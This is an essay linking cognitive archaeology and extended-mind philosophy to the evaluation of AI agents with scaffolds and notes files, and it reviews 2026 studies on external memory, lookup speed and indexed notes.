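Work with apes gives some idea of what a hominin on the island would have needed. Trained bonobos have struck sharp flakes from stone, but only with constant encouragement and rewards. They did not take up free-hand percussion, and most of what they made lacked the controlled flaking of the earliest hominin tools. The article *Cognition* compares the mental demands of 11 ways of using stone and finds a marked gap between capuchin monkeys pounding rocks and the knapping at Lomekwi in Kenya, about 3.3 million years ago. It finds a smaller gap between some kinds of knapping and chimpanzees' nut-cracking. These findings make it less likely that an ape's abilities were enough for Oldowan knapping, but they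 don't settle whether hominins learned it by copying, because a hominin could have been a better problem-solver than a bonobo and still have learned mostly alone.

### Does 4E cognition shorten the chain?

Wynn and colleagues say that the 4E approach lets archaeologists "engage directly with the archaeological record" because it treats the tool as part of the thinking. If knapping was itself a way of thinking, as material engagement theory holds, archaeologists no longer have to make the doubtful inference from an action to a hidden mental process.

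Archaeologists who take the 4E approach would still have to reconstruct the knapper's actions. The grip, glances and swing are gone, and archaeologists infer them from scars on the stone, often by watching modern knappers. The 4E approach therefore removes at most one step, the inference from action to mental ability. That step is still needed to answer the original question about the maker's abilities, such as whether the maker could plan ten blows ahead.

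The history of writing shows how much about makers' minds still has to be inferred from what they made. Overmann and Wynn, in *Materiality and Human Cognition*, describe how Mesopotamian signs that began as pictures stopped looking like the things they stood for between about 3000 and 2400 BC. They attribute this partly to more practised handwriting and partly to training of the part of the scribes' brains that recognises objects, though the evidence about the brain comes from modern readers. They say that they infer changes in behaviour and psychology from changes in objects, as traditional cognitive archaeology does. Treating the clay tablet as part of the mind doesn't solve what Wheeler, in *Cognitive Change and Material Culture*, calls "the problem of ancient minds", which is that dead people can't take reaction-time tests and their decomposed brains can't usefully be scanned.

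The 4E approach therefore mostly relabels the evidence about the maker's own abilities. It is more useful for suggesting simpler explanations, such as Tomlinson's, which archaeologists looking for a mental template might overlook. But Moore and Perston's experiments led them to a similar caution without counting the stone as part of anyone's mind.

Inferring ability from a finished product takes few steps if the question is about the whole activity, including the tools and materials. A handaxe is strong evidence that somebody with hands, a hammer and that piece of stone could make a handaxe. Assessors can draw the same kind of conclusion about an AI agent working with its tools, memory and scaffold.

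### Successes and failures of an AI agent

When an agent passes a test, the assessor learns that the model can do the task with this scaffold, at least sometimes, but not whether it could do the task alone. A failure shows only that the combination of model and scaffold failed on that attempt. The model might still succeed with a better scaffold.

The software-repair agent described earlier fixed an invoicing program after the scaffold put an old note back into the prompt. To judge the model from that success, an assessor can ask, as the archaeologists do of toolmakers, what is the least it could have contributed, given everything the scaffold did. The model had to propose changes, write down which one had failed, and use the note later. It did not have to retain that information for forty steps, because the notes file stored it.

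Suppose the same program goes to an agent with a different scaffold. The model proposes a small edit, and the scaffold runs the tests, undoes the edit if any test fails and prompts the model for another. The first nineteen edits fail and the twentieth passes. The finished program could be identical to the one the first agent produced, but here the scaffold's tests separated the one good edit from the nineteen bad ones. If each proposal had an independent 5% chance of being right, twenty proposals would include at least one good one about 64% of the time, so this success requires very little of the model. The repaired program is not evidence that the model understood the rounding fault, although it may have done so by the twentieth attempt.

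An assessor could test this much as Moore and Perston did, by removing the planning and keeping the rest of the process. They could run the same scaffold with random edits or a much weaker model. If this version repaired the program about as often, the original success would be poor evidence of the stronger model's ability. If it almost never did, the stronger model must have contributed something the checks could not supply.

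The success is still full evidence of what the model and scaffold can do together. A company that wants its invoices corrected has no reason to care which part found the answer. Neither does an assessor worried about break-ins, because anyone who has both parts can combine them.

An agent's failure may not show that its model lacks an ability. Without its notes file, the first agent might run out of attempts before it tried the tax step. It would be wrong to conclude that the model could not find the fault in that step, since one line in the prompt was enough to send it there. Judging all handaxe makers by the handaxes from the upper layers at Nadaouiyeh would be a similar mistake.

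Repeated failure can still be informative, because an ability that never appears despite many good opportunities probably isn't there. The 900,000 years of Oldowan tools are informative for the same reason. Suppose a model in a certain scaffold would succeed in one attempt out of ten. It would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, but fifty times in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Fifty failures in a row are therefore strong evidence that the model succeeds less than 10% of the time in that scaffold.

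Fifty failures with one scaffold are much weaker evidence about the model than about the model and scaffold together, because all fifty attempts could have failed for the same reason, such as a missing notes file or a tool that returned garbled output. The evidence for a real inability is stronger if the model still fails after skilled people have tried several quite different scaffolds and given it enough time in each. Archaeologists can't create new opportunities for past toolmakers to show an ability, but an assessor can do this for a model by changing the scaffold and running the same model again.

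## When is a tool part of the thinking?

An assessor can measure how much an agent depends on its notes file by removing the file and running the same model again, but this doesn't show whether the file was part of the agent's thinking. Deciding that requires a general rule for what counts as part of thinking, and the facts about knapping can't provide one. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with people and notebooks in mind.

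### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

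Their parity principle generalises this: a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

Their other example is about belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, and he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They add a Twin Otto, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men differ in belief although they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

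Someone could explain Otto's walk by a belief that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers think this takes "one step too many", because nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also list the features that make Otto a clear case:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he accepts it automatically when he finds it;
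- he consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure about the last one, since people may pick up beliefs they never consciously accepted. They also expect borderline cases with no definite answer.

### The notes file as a notebook

The repair agent's notes file held one useful line, a warning that rounding at the adding-up step breaks refunds. How often the model consults that line depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold puts the file into every prompt, the model has steadier access than Otto, who can't take his notebook into the shower. If the model has to request the file, it may sometimes act without reading it. Access is easy once the text is in the prompt, though some readings of parity would also limit how long retrieval may take. The model might accept the warning and go straight to the tax step, or it might check the warning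 by trying the old change again. The model wrote the line itself after the tests failed.

So two agents with the same model and the same file could get different verdicts. An assessor can measure most of this, for example by counting how often the model reads its notes before acting, or by copying the Twin Otto case, changing "tax step" to "discount step" in the file and seeing where the model looks next.

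The parity principle itself is harder to apply, because it asks what we would say if the process happened in the head, and a model has no obvious head. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the context window to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge, and the scaffold's external storage to a notebook. On that comparison, we would say the agent remembered the warning if it had stayed in the context window, so by parity we should say the same when the warning is in the file. But a critic could draw the boundary around the trained network and treat the context window as external text that the network reads. Clark and Chalmers could assume that Otto has a mind and ask how far it extends, whereas people disagree about whether a language model thinks at all.

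### Tools that work differently from brains

Later supporters of the extended view, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, dropped the demand that a tool should work like a part of the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes this "second wave", which holds that a tool can belong to a thinking process because it complements the brain. For example, actors at the Globe Theatre had to keep a huge number of parts ready, and they used props, plot diagrams and the layout of the stage to help them remember. These aids were useful because they did things that the actors' memories did badly.

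The notes file fits this view better than it fits strict parity. It keeps the exact wording of a warning for as long as the file exists, which is useful to the agent because its context window doesn't keep the wording that long.

Richard Heersmink, whose work Osler draws on, treats integration as a matter of degree. It depends on how information flows between person and tool, how accessible the tool is, how long the two stay coupled, and how far the person trusts it. It also depends on how easily the person can interpret the information, how personalised the tool is, how little the person notices it in use, and how much it transforms their thinking. Otto's notebook scores high on most of these, while a metro map scores low for someone visiting a city for a few days.

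The notes file rates high on some of Heersmink's dimensions: information flows both ways, access is easy, and the notes are specific to one program and its faults. But the pairing may last for only a single repair. The file also doesn't change the model's weights, so it transforms the model less than years with a notebook would transform Otto, unless the developers later train the model on such records. It isn't clear what "noticing the tool" would mean for a model. Heersmink's list has no rule for weighing the dimensions against each other, so two people could agree on how the file rates on each one and still disagree about whether it is part of the agent's thinking.

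Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, worry instead that these dimensions work well only for passive tools. Their example is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. The player may feel completely at one with the racket, although its corrections produce part of the stroke. A plain notes file is as passive as Otto's notebook. But if the scaffold uses a second language model to summarise the notes, the file is more like the racket, because the first model may act on judgements it never made.

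### Coupled, but not a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that many arguments for the extended mind contain a simple mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake is to infer that one thing is a constituent, or part, of another because the two are coupled, meaning that each keeps affecting the other. Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* gives the example of tiredness and sleep. Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other.

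Clark's 2006 reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes Adams and Aizawa's joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The joke is a little unfair, since no single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet brain cells are part of whatever does. The extended view is that Otto and the notebook together remember the address, which doesn't require the notebook to remember anything by itself.

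This answers the joke but not the objection. Adams and Aizawa can still ask why we should say that Otto and his notebook remember together, rather than that Otto's brain remembers with the notebook's help. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they complain that Clark gives little more than a hint of what makes something cognitive.

They propose that cognition involves "nonderived content", which is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to a street only because people use those marks that way. By this standard, the notes file is not part of any thinking. But the standard might exclude the model too, because philosophers disagree about whether a language model's internal states mean anything apart from what people read into its words.

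In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, Kaplan (2012) points out that there is no agreed theory of how nonderived content arises, and that Adams and Aizawa themselves admit it is unclear which objects have it. Nonderived content is therefore a poor test for a new kind of system.

Robert Rupert defends the embedded alternative in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He thinks accepting the extended view would change how cognitive scientists do research, and that we can explain the same behaviour without it. For example, Otto's brain stores where to look, and his notebook supplies the address when he looks. In *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?* (2013), Wheeler raises the same issue about gestures, asking whether people who move their hands as they work something out are ever literally thinking with them.

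According to Kaplan, Rupert also argues that external memory differs from brain memory in details that matter. For instance, a remembered address can fade or get mixed up with another one, which doesn't happen to an address written in ink. Clark and Wheeler reply that parity requires only a more general similarity, such as storing information and using it to guide action. Kaplan finds no independent reason to prefer either level of detail.

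At the general level, a great many things also count as part of the thinking, a problem that Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, calls "cognitive bloat". For example, the repair agent's notes file stores information that guides later steps, but so does the half-repaired program, which holds the results of every edit so far and determines which tests fail next. Anyone who counts the file for this reason has to explain why the program doesn't count as well.

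### Clark's version and Malafouris's

Clark and Malafouris both place some thinking outside the skull, but for different reasons. Clark's argument relies on functionalism, the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a text file can in principle hold a memory as well as ink or brain tissue can, provided the rest of the system does enough of what minds do. Functionalism is widely held, but Kaplan notes that a critic may reasonably reject it.

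Malafouris starts from how people handle materials. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast his favourite example, the potter's clay, with Otto's notebook. The notebook is useful because the address in it stays the same between readings, whereas the clay is useful because it changes under the potter's hands.

Wheeler's *The Revolution will not be Optimised* describes a full-strength 4E position that would reject two orthodox ideas: that thinking happens entirely in the head, and that intelligent action depends on representations, inner states that stand for things in the world. Enactive theorists who go this far can't easily treat the notes file as memory, because the file is useful only for the information it holds about rounding and refunds. Clark's version carries over to software fairly easily, but the enactive version faces this difficulty even before anyone asks whether a thinking system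 needs a living body.

### Changing the part and watching the whole

Kaplan wanted a test that didn't depend on any theory of the mind, and borrowed one from the philosopher Carl Craver, who had studied how neuroscientists identify the parts of a mechanism. The test, called mutual manipulability, needs two kinds of experiment. In the "bottom-up" kind, researchers change the supposed part and see whether the performance of the whole changes. In the "top-down" kind, they set the whole to work and see whether the part changes.

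For example, when experimenters vibrated monkeys' skin, certain brain cells fired in time with the vibrations. Decades later, other experimenters trained monkeys to indicate which of two vibrations was faster. When they replaced one of the vibrations with electrical stimulation of those same cells, the monkeys did the task as well as before. Together, the two results are good evidence that the cells are part of the mechanism for telling vibrations apart.

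Using both experiments helps separate parts from background conditions. People's reaching movements change when researchers double or halve the force of gravity, but reaching doesn't affect gravity, so gravity is background. Bluefin tuna swim about seven times faster than their muscles alone should allow, because they exploit currents and swirls in the water. Some of the swirls come from the tuna's own tail. Changing these swirls would change the fish's speed, and swimming changes the swirls, so Kaplan counts them as part of the tuna's swimming mechanism.

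Otto's notebook also appears to pass the test. If someone changes the address in it, Otto goes to the wrong street, and if someone gives Otto something to remember, he writes it down there. Kaplan calls this result provisional because nobody has done the experiment.

Engineers already do the bottom-up experiment, which they call ablation, when they remove a component of a scaffold and rerun a benchmark. In the earlier example, the repair agent fixed 60 of 100 faults with its notes file and 45 without it. For the top-down experiment, they only need to start a repair and check whether the file changes. It changes whenever the model adds a line, so the notes file passes both halves of the test.

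By contrast, a fixed instruction in the prompt, such as an order to run the tests after every edit, behaves like gravity in the reaching experiment. Rewording it could change the score, but no amount of repair work changes the instruction. Yet the instruction might add 30 repairs to the score and the notes file only 15. Passing Kaplan's test therefore doesn't show how much a component matters to the score, which is usually what an assessor wants to know. Failing the test doesn't rule a component out as a part either, since Kaplan offers it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

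### Does the test find parts?

Krickel objects that too many things pass the test. The main example is an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. Instead of memorising the pattern, they kept looking back at it, and when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan takes this as a sign that eye movements are part of the memory process. But arm movements pass the same test. Holding a person's arms still stops the copying, and changing the pattern changes how the arms move. Nobody thinks this shows that the mind extends into the arms. The half-repaired program passes for a similar reason.

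Krickel's remedy is to count only the components that an ability requires no matter how researchers test it. This excludes arm movements, because people could describe the pattern aloud instead. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) accept this remedy in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* and think that eye movements plausibly still count. That is doubtful, because psychologists also test working memory by reading out lists of digits, which people can repeat without looking at anything.

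The notes file has a similar problem. It doesn't count as part of the thinking in any memory test short enough to fit in the context window, but it does in tasks that run past it. The answer therefore depends on whether we describe the ability as "remembering" or as "remembering after the scaffold has cut the conversation".

Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that no experiment of this kind can establish that something is a part. In a clean experiment on causes, researchers intervene on one thing, and the intervention affects a second thing only through the first. But if eye movements are part of the copying, nobody can change the copying without also directly changing some of its parts. Philosophers call an intervention that directly changes both things "fat-handed". On a strict reading of Craver's test, then, nothing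 could qualify as part of a cognitive process, even inside the brain.

A looser reading permits fat-handed experiments, which change both things at once, where one thing is part of the other. But researchers must then know the parts before they begin. The results would also fit a rival account in which the two things are distinct and the experiment changes each separately. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can refute a particular claim that something is a part, but can't prove one. The choice between the accounts then depends on considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power, and they expect each side to favour the considerations that suit it.

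Gillett and colleagues defend a revised test that Craver and others published in 2021. It describes a task by its input and output. The experimenter supplies the input, here the pattern and a signal to start, and watches whether the eyes move before the copy is finished. Because the experimenter acts only on the input, the experiment isn't fat-handed.

This answers the technical complaint well, but the experiment now shows only that the eye movements lie on the causal path between the pattern and the copy. Rupert could accept that, and say the same of Otto's notebook, without giving up anything. Likewise, everyone can agree that the notes file lies on the causal path between the fault report that goes into the repair agent and the repaired program that comes out.

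### What a forecast needs

An assessor who wants to forecast the agent's performance needs to estimate

P(success | model, notes, task),

which is the chance of a successful repair given a particular model, particular contents of the notes file and a particular kind of task. To estimate it, the assessor sets these to different values and counts the repairs. Someone with the embedded view calls the notes an outside cause of the result, and someone with the extended view calls them a part of the thinker, but the formula is the same for both. Both expect 45 repairs when the file is gone. Both also expect a false line about the discount step to send the model to the wrong place, if the model trusts its notes.

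The two views agree because they accept the same facts about what affects what and how strongly. They differ over which of the causes to call parts. Clark and Chalmers write that removing the external component lowers a system's competence "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". If the two losses look alike, we can't infer from the loss which kind of thing was removed. To forecast a system's competence, we therefore need to know what it depends on, and knowing which of those things are parts of it wouldn't improve the forecast.

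Baumgartner and Wilutzky mention one extra prediction. If one thing is a constituent of another, the link between them should hold in every later experiment, whereas a merely causal link might break. This difference could matter in principle, but if a new model has such a large context window that the notes file stops making any difference, the assessor will revise the forecast on either view. Supporters of the extended view will say that the file is no longer part of the agent's thinking, and supporters of the embedded view will say that it is no longer useful.

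Clark and Chalmers also insist that their view changes how scientists work, and they may be right. A researcher who regards the file as part of the agent's memory might think of testing how well the model writes notes, while a colleague who doesn't would test only the model's answers. That is a reason to keep the extended view as a source of experiments. But once both sides know about an experiment, the view gives its supporters no reason to predict a different result.

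### Knowledge, blame and identity

People also want to judge agents, and some of those judgements could depend on whether a tool constitutes part of the agent's thinking. Suppose the repair agent makes the bad rounding change a second time, and customers lose their refunds. The warning was in the notes file, but the scaffold failed to retrieve it. The two sides agree about these events but disagree about whether the agent knew the change was dangerous. If the file is to the agent what the notebook is to Otto, then the agent knew but failed to recall it. On the embedded view, the agent only had a record that it hadn't read.

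Blame may not depend on whether an agent's files count as its memory. A court or a contract could make the company that runs the agent answerable for whatever is in them either way. An investigator would still need to find out whether retrieving the note would have prevented the damage, which is a question about dependence. Osler attributes some errors to the whole process that spans a person and an AI system, for example when a chatbot's mistake becomes embedded in someone's memory of an event. This may fairly describe where the error arose, but it doesn't identify who should have caught it.

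Much the same is true of credit. Clark and Chalmers say that when people use the world to help them think, we should spread "epistemic credit" beyond the head. If we count the file as part of the agent's thinking, we might say that the agent remembered the warning rather than that the model made good use of a record, but we still can't tell from this how many of the 15 extra repairs are due to the file.

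Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook does seem much worse than stealing a tourist's guidebook, but mostly because Otto depends on his notebook, and a supporter of the embedded view can give that dependence just as much weight. Deleting an agent's notes would be a comparable wrong only if the agent can be wronged, which none of these tests can establish.

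Whether notes are part of an agent's thinking seems to matter most when deciding if it is still the same agent. Two copies of one model with different notes are like Otto and Twin Otto, and on the extended view they differ in what they believe. Replacing the model but keeping the notes would leave part of the old agent in place. Taken strictly, this view would make a long-running agent slightly different every time it wrote a line, and a body that had approved it would have to reassess it each day. To avoid that, the body would have to decide how large a change in behaviour calls for a new test, and then measure how much the agent's behaviour changes when its notes do.

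## Can part of an AI agent's memory lie outside the model?

The repair agent's warning about refunds was in its notes file. It was never in the model's weights, and it had dropped out of the context window by the time the agent needed it. If memory just means stored information that an agent can use later, part of this agent's memory clearly lay outside the model. It is harder to say how much the agent depended on it. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to measure such dependence, based on how large a learner has to be, how fast a store returns information, and how many pages an agent has to read. All three also connect their results to the extended view, but measurements alone are not enough to support that view.

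### A folded page

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It defines an artefact as an observation that guarantees the learner made some different observation earlier. An artefact in this sense doesn't have to be something an agent made.

Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded at some earlier time, and she doesn't have to remember the page number. In symbols, an observation o is an artefact of an earlier observation o′ if

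P(o′ occurred earlier | o occurs now) = 1.

Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns a history H, which is a list of m observations and the actions between them. If H contains an artefact and the observation it guarantees, we can delete the guaranteed observation and be left with a shorter history H′ that is just as informative about the next observation:

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′).

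I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result follows because the information in H equals the information in H′ plus whatever the deleted observation adds once H′ is known. That observation adds nothing, because H′ still contains the artefact, which makes the observation certain. Several artefacts allow several deletions if each guarantees a different observation.

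The proof assumes that the artefact reveals exactly how long ago the earlier observation occurred, which the definition doesn't guarantee. A folded page, for example, looks the same after a day or a month. The theorem is also only about information. It doesn't show that a smaller learner could use the saving, which is why Martin and colleagues also ran experiments.

One proposed test compares a learner's performance in two environments. The first contains artefacts, which are observations that guarantee that a particular earlier observation occurred. The second is an "artefactless copy" with the same observations, actions and rewards, but with enough added randomness that no observation guarantees an earlier one. A learner externalises memory if it does better in the first environment than any learner of the same design, and of the same size or smaller, does in the copy. The extra size a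 learner needs to do as well in the copy measures how much memory the environment supplied.

If randomness makes a sign right only 99 times in 100, the sign no longer gives a guarantee and so is not an artefact on this definition, but a learner could rely on it almost as heavily. Martin and colleagues used a simpler control, a maze with no path drawn in it. Strictly, even that maze contains artefacts, because every attempt starts in the same cell, so a view of any other cell guarantees an earlier view of the starting cell. The experiments therefore measure how much a visible path helps, not how much artefacts in general help.

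### Mazes with and without a path

The maze is a 13-by-13 grid of cells, each with its own faint pattern of black dots. The learner sees its cell and the eight around it as a 24-by-24-pixel image, but it can't see the walls or the goal. Reaching the goal earns one point and sends the learner back to the start.

Martin and colleagues tested a linear learner and small neural networks with two or three layers. The linear learner gives each pixel a weight for each of the four possible moves, adds up the weighted pixels, and usually picks the move with the highest total. They ran each combination of learner and maze 30 times, with different random starting weights. The table gives the average number of times the linear learner reached the goal.

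| What the learner could see | 16 weights per move | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Path from a random walk | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks, such as circles and diamonds | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
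| The learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

A learner that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per move scored more than three times as much as a learner with 64 weights per move and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path externalised at most 48 weights per move, the difference between 64 and 16. But their scores suggest that 48 is closer to a minimum, because a learner without a path needed somewhere between 64 and 256 weights per move to match the learner with 16 weights and a path.

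Linear learners with fewer weights also receive less of the image, so the number of weights doesn't measure memory alone either. A learner with 16 weights receives only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle. The neural networks all received the whole image, and the shortest path helped them too, but by less. For example, a network with three layers of 16 units scored 4,313 with the path and 3,658 without it.

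The random and misleading paths also helped most of the linear learners. A learner with 256 weights that saw either a random path or only landmarks beat a learner with 400 weights and no path. These learners can't have succeeded just by following a path to the goal. More likely, the marks helped them tell places apart, which is hard when the cells differ only by faint dots. It is a stretch to call the marks, even the shortest path, the learner's memory, because the experimenters drew them and they record nothing that the learner did.

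The learner's own trail comes closest to a notes file. The learner leaves a noisy line wherever it goes, and the line gradually fades. It gets no reward for leaving the line but can use it later. With 256 weights, the trail raised the score from 6,842 to 7,599, about 11%. This learner also beat the one with 400 weights and no path, so it passed the paper's test for externalised memory. But the larger learner was easy to beat, since it also did worse than the learner with 256 weights and no path. The evidence that a learner can store memory in its own trail is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can use a path somebody drew for it.

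Some philosophers count the trails that slime mould leaves behind as external memory. Martin and colleagues argue that the paths in their experiments meet the same criteria: a path is useful, it can change, and the learning process selects what is relevant. The fixed paths fail the second criterion, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that the criteria need refining. A supporter of the embedded view could accept these criteria and still call a path an outside aid, since the experiments show only that marks in the surroundings can replace part of a larger learner.

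An earlier example shows that whether memory counts as external can depend on where researchers draw the boundary. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes a task in which a learner travels back and forth between a loading place and an unloading place. A learner that can't see whether it is carrying a load doesn't know which way to go. One bit of external memory solves the problem. The learner sets the bit when it unloads, and goes right as long as the bit is set and the learner hasn't reached the loading place. The paper describes the agent as the learning program plus its memory bits, but the program receives those bits as part of its input. The same bit is therefore inside the agent but outside the learning program, and the choice of description doesn't affect how well the task is done.

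These learners are all tiny compared with a language model, and they were still adjusting their weights while they used the path. The model in an AI agent has a fixed size and fixed weights, so a notes file can't reduce the number of weights it needs. A comparable experiment would measure how much stronger a model without notes has to be to match a weaker model with them.

### How fast does a memory have to be?

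Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory partly because he always had it with him and could consult it easily. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn these two conditions into a limit on access time. They argue that a store can be part of an agent's working memory only if a lookup takes so little time compared with a reasoning step that the agent can do one at every step.

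Suppose the model spends r seconds reasoning at each step, each lookup takes c seconds, and the agent makes f lookups per step. The step then takes r + fc seconds in total, of which fc goes on memory. If the designer allows memory to take up at most a share b of the total time, then

fc ≤ b(r + fc).

Moving the terms with f to one side gives (1 − b)fc ≤ br, so the largest number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

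f = (b/(1 − b)) × (r/c).

With b = 0.1 and r = 1 second, memory can take about 0.111 seconds per step. A store that runs inside the agent's own program takes about 116.6 microseconds per lookup, which allows about 953 lookups per step. A store on a distant server takes about 312 milliseconds, which allows only about 0.36, or roughly one lookup every three steps. Most of that time, about 200 milliseconds, is spent sending the query to an online service that turns it into a list of numbers for the store to compare. A small program on the agent's own computer can do the same conversion in about 32 microseconds.

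The formula is a sensible guide for engineers, but it has odd consequences as a criterion for what belongs to a mind. Khan and Lipizzi accept that Otto's notebook is too slow to be working memory and class it as long-term memory. They also accept that a slow store would count as working memory for a slow enough thinker. It follows that speeding up a model can remove a store from the agent's working memory, even if the store stays the same. For example, a store that takes 110 milliseconds allows about one lookup per step if the model reasons for a second, but only one every ten steps if a faster model reasons for a tenth of a second.

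Khan and Lipizzi tested whether speed affects results as well as waiting times. An agent had to deal with 24 security alerts over four turns, and half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts. The model saw only the last four exchanges, so it lost track of what it had already investigated. Before each investigation, scaffold code checked a store of past investigations and blocked any repeat. The checks in each turn had a combined limit of 100 milliseconds, and the code skipped any check that didn't fit. The researchers then added a delay to each check and changed nothing else.

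Two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, repeated none of the 12 duplicated investigations when there was no added delay in checking the memory store. They repeated about four on average when each check took 30 milliseconds longer, and 7.2 when it took 110 milliseconds longer. The store gave the same correct answers at every speed, so the repeats came entirely from checks that the agent had no time to make.

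This is good evidence that the agent depended on the checks. But the time limit guaranteed some of the effect, since a check that takes 110 milliseconds can't finish within a 100-millisecond limit. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the limit to 500 milliseconds, GPT-5-nano repeated only 1.6 investigations even with the slowest store. The models also repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average with a much simpler arrangement, in which the scaffold copied the contents of the store into the prompt once at the start of each turn. Checking at every step has an advantage over this mainly when a duplicate arrives in the same turn as the original.

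Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of speed or reliability can answer Adams and Aizawa's coupling objection. They argue only that if the context window counts as working memory because of the job it does, a store that does the same job within the same step should count too. Even then, it is unclear whose memory the store would be. In the alerts experiment, the scaffold handled the lookups and blocking, while the models alone recognised only about five of the 12 duplicates. So the store is a better candidate for the working memory of the whole agent than for that of the model.

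### Fast memory that agents seldom read

In another experiment by Khan and Lipizzi, a user planning a trip states five requirements early in a six-turn conversation and finally asks the agent to list them. The agent sees only the last four messages, so the requirements are out of view by then. Khan and Lipizzi ran four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, five times each. Without a memory tool, the agents recalled none of the requirements in any run, even after a warning that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and recalling facts, each model recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 requirements on average.

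The agents also recalled all five requirements in all 20 runs without a store, when the instructions told them to end every reply by restating all the requirements so far. Each restatement kept the list inside the context window. The rise from zero therefore shows that the agents needed some way to carry the facts forward, but not that it had to be outside the context window. The external store is cheaper over time, because an agent that restates its list has to write it out again in every reply. In a version with 25 turns, restating cost 23–58% more than having no memory at all, while an improved version of the store cost at most 26% more.

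Although a lookup took only a fraction of a millisecond, the agents read the store only once per run. They saved between 7 and 17 items, often repeating the same requirement in different words. The one lookup returned at most eight items, so these repeats crowded out other requirements. When the scaffold silently blocked near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, even though the agents read the store no more often.

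The instructions probably explain much of this, because they told the agents to use the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information but didn't tell them to check the store before each reply. Still, the experiment shows that an agent won't necessarily use a store all the time just because it is fast. Khan and Lipizzi point out that a store a thousand times slower would have given the same score, and they don't claim that this one was working memory. For an agent to consult its store as regularly as Otto consults his notebook, either the model has to be disposed to look things up or the scaffold has to do it every time.

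### The Library Theorem

How an agent's notes are organised also affects how useful they are. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) compares an agent that must search its notes page by page with one that has an index. A page is the most text a model can take in at one step.

If the notes fill N pages in no known order, the agent may have to read all N of them to find one fact, and on average it will read (N + 1)/2. With an index, each index page lists k ranges of entries and directs the agent to a narrower index page or to the fact itself, so the agent needs at most

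log_k N + 1

page reads, with the logarithm rounded up. For a million pages and an index with 100 entries per page, that is four reads instead of an average of about 500,000.

The gap widens when an agent adds to its notes as it works. An agent that writes one page and looks up one earlier fact at each of 1,000 steps could need about 500,000 page reads in total without an index, but at most 3,000 with the same kind of index as before.

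Computer scientists already use this mathematics to explain why databases have indexes, and Mainen's contribution is to apply it to language models. The theorem assumes that the index already exists and is kept up to date, that the entries have a definite order, and that the agent can look up an exact name. The repair agent's notes may not fit these assumptions. The note "Rounding at the adding-up step breaks refunds" could belong under rounding, refunds or tax, and a model that files it under one may later look under another. The theorem also uses the worst case for comparison, an agent that knows nothing about where anything is.

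Mainen tested the prediction by asking models to find the value paired with a given key in a store with ten entries per page. For 500 random entries, GPT-4o-mini typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with it. This count excludes the index itself, which gets longer as the store grows. When Mainen sorted the pages but provided no index, GPT-4o-mini still typically read 21 pages, while the much stronger GPT-5.4 read only five because it could keep halving the range left to search. How much an agent gains from an index therefore depends partly on the model.

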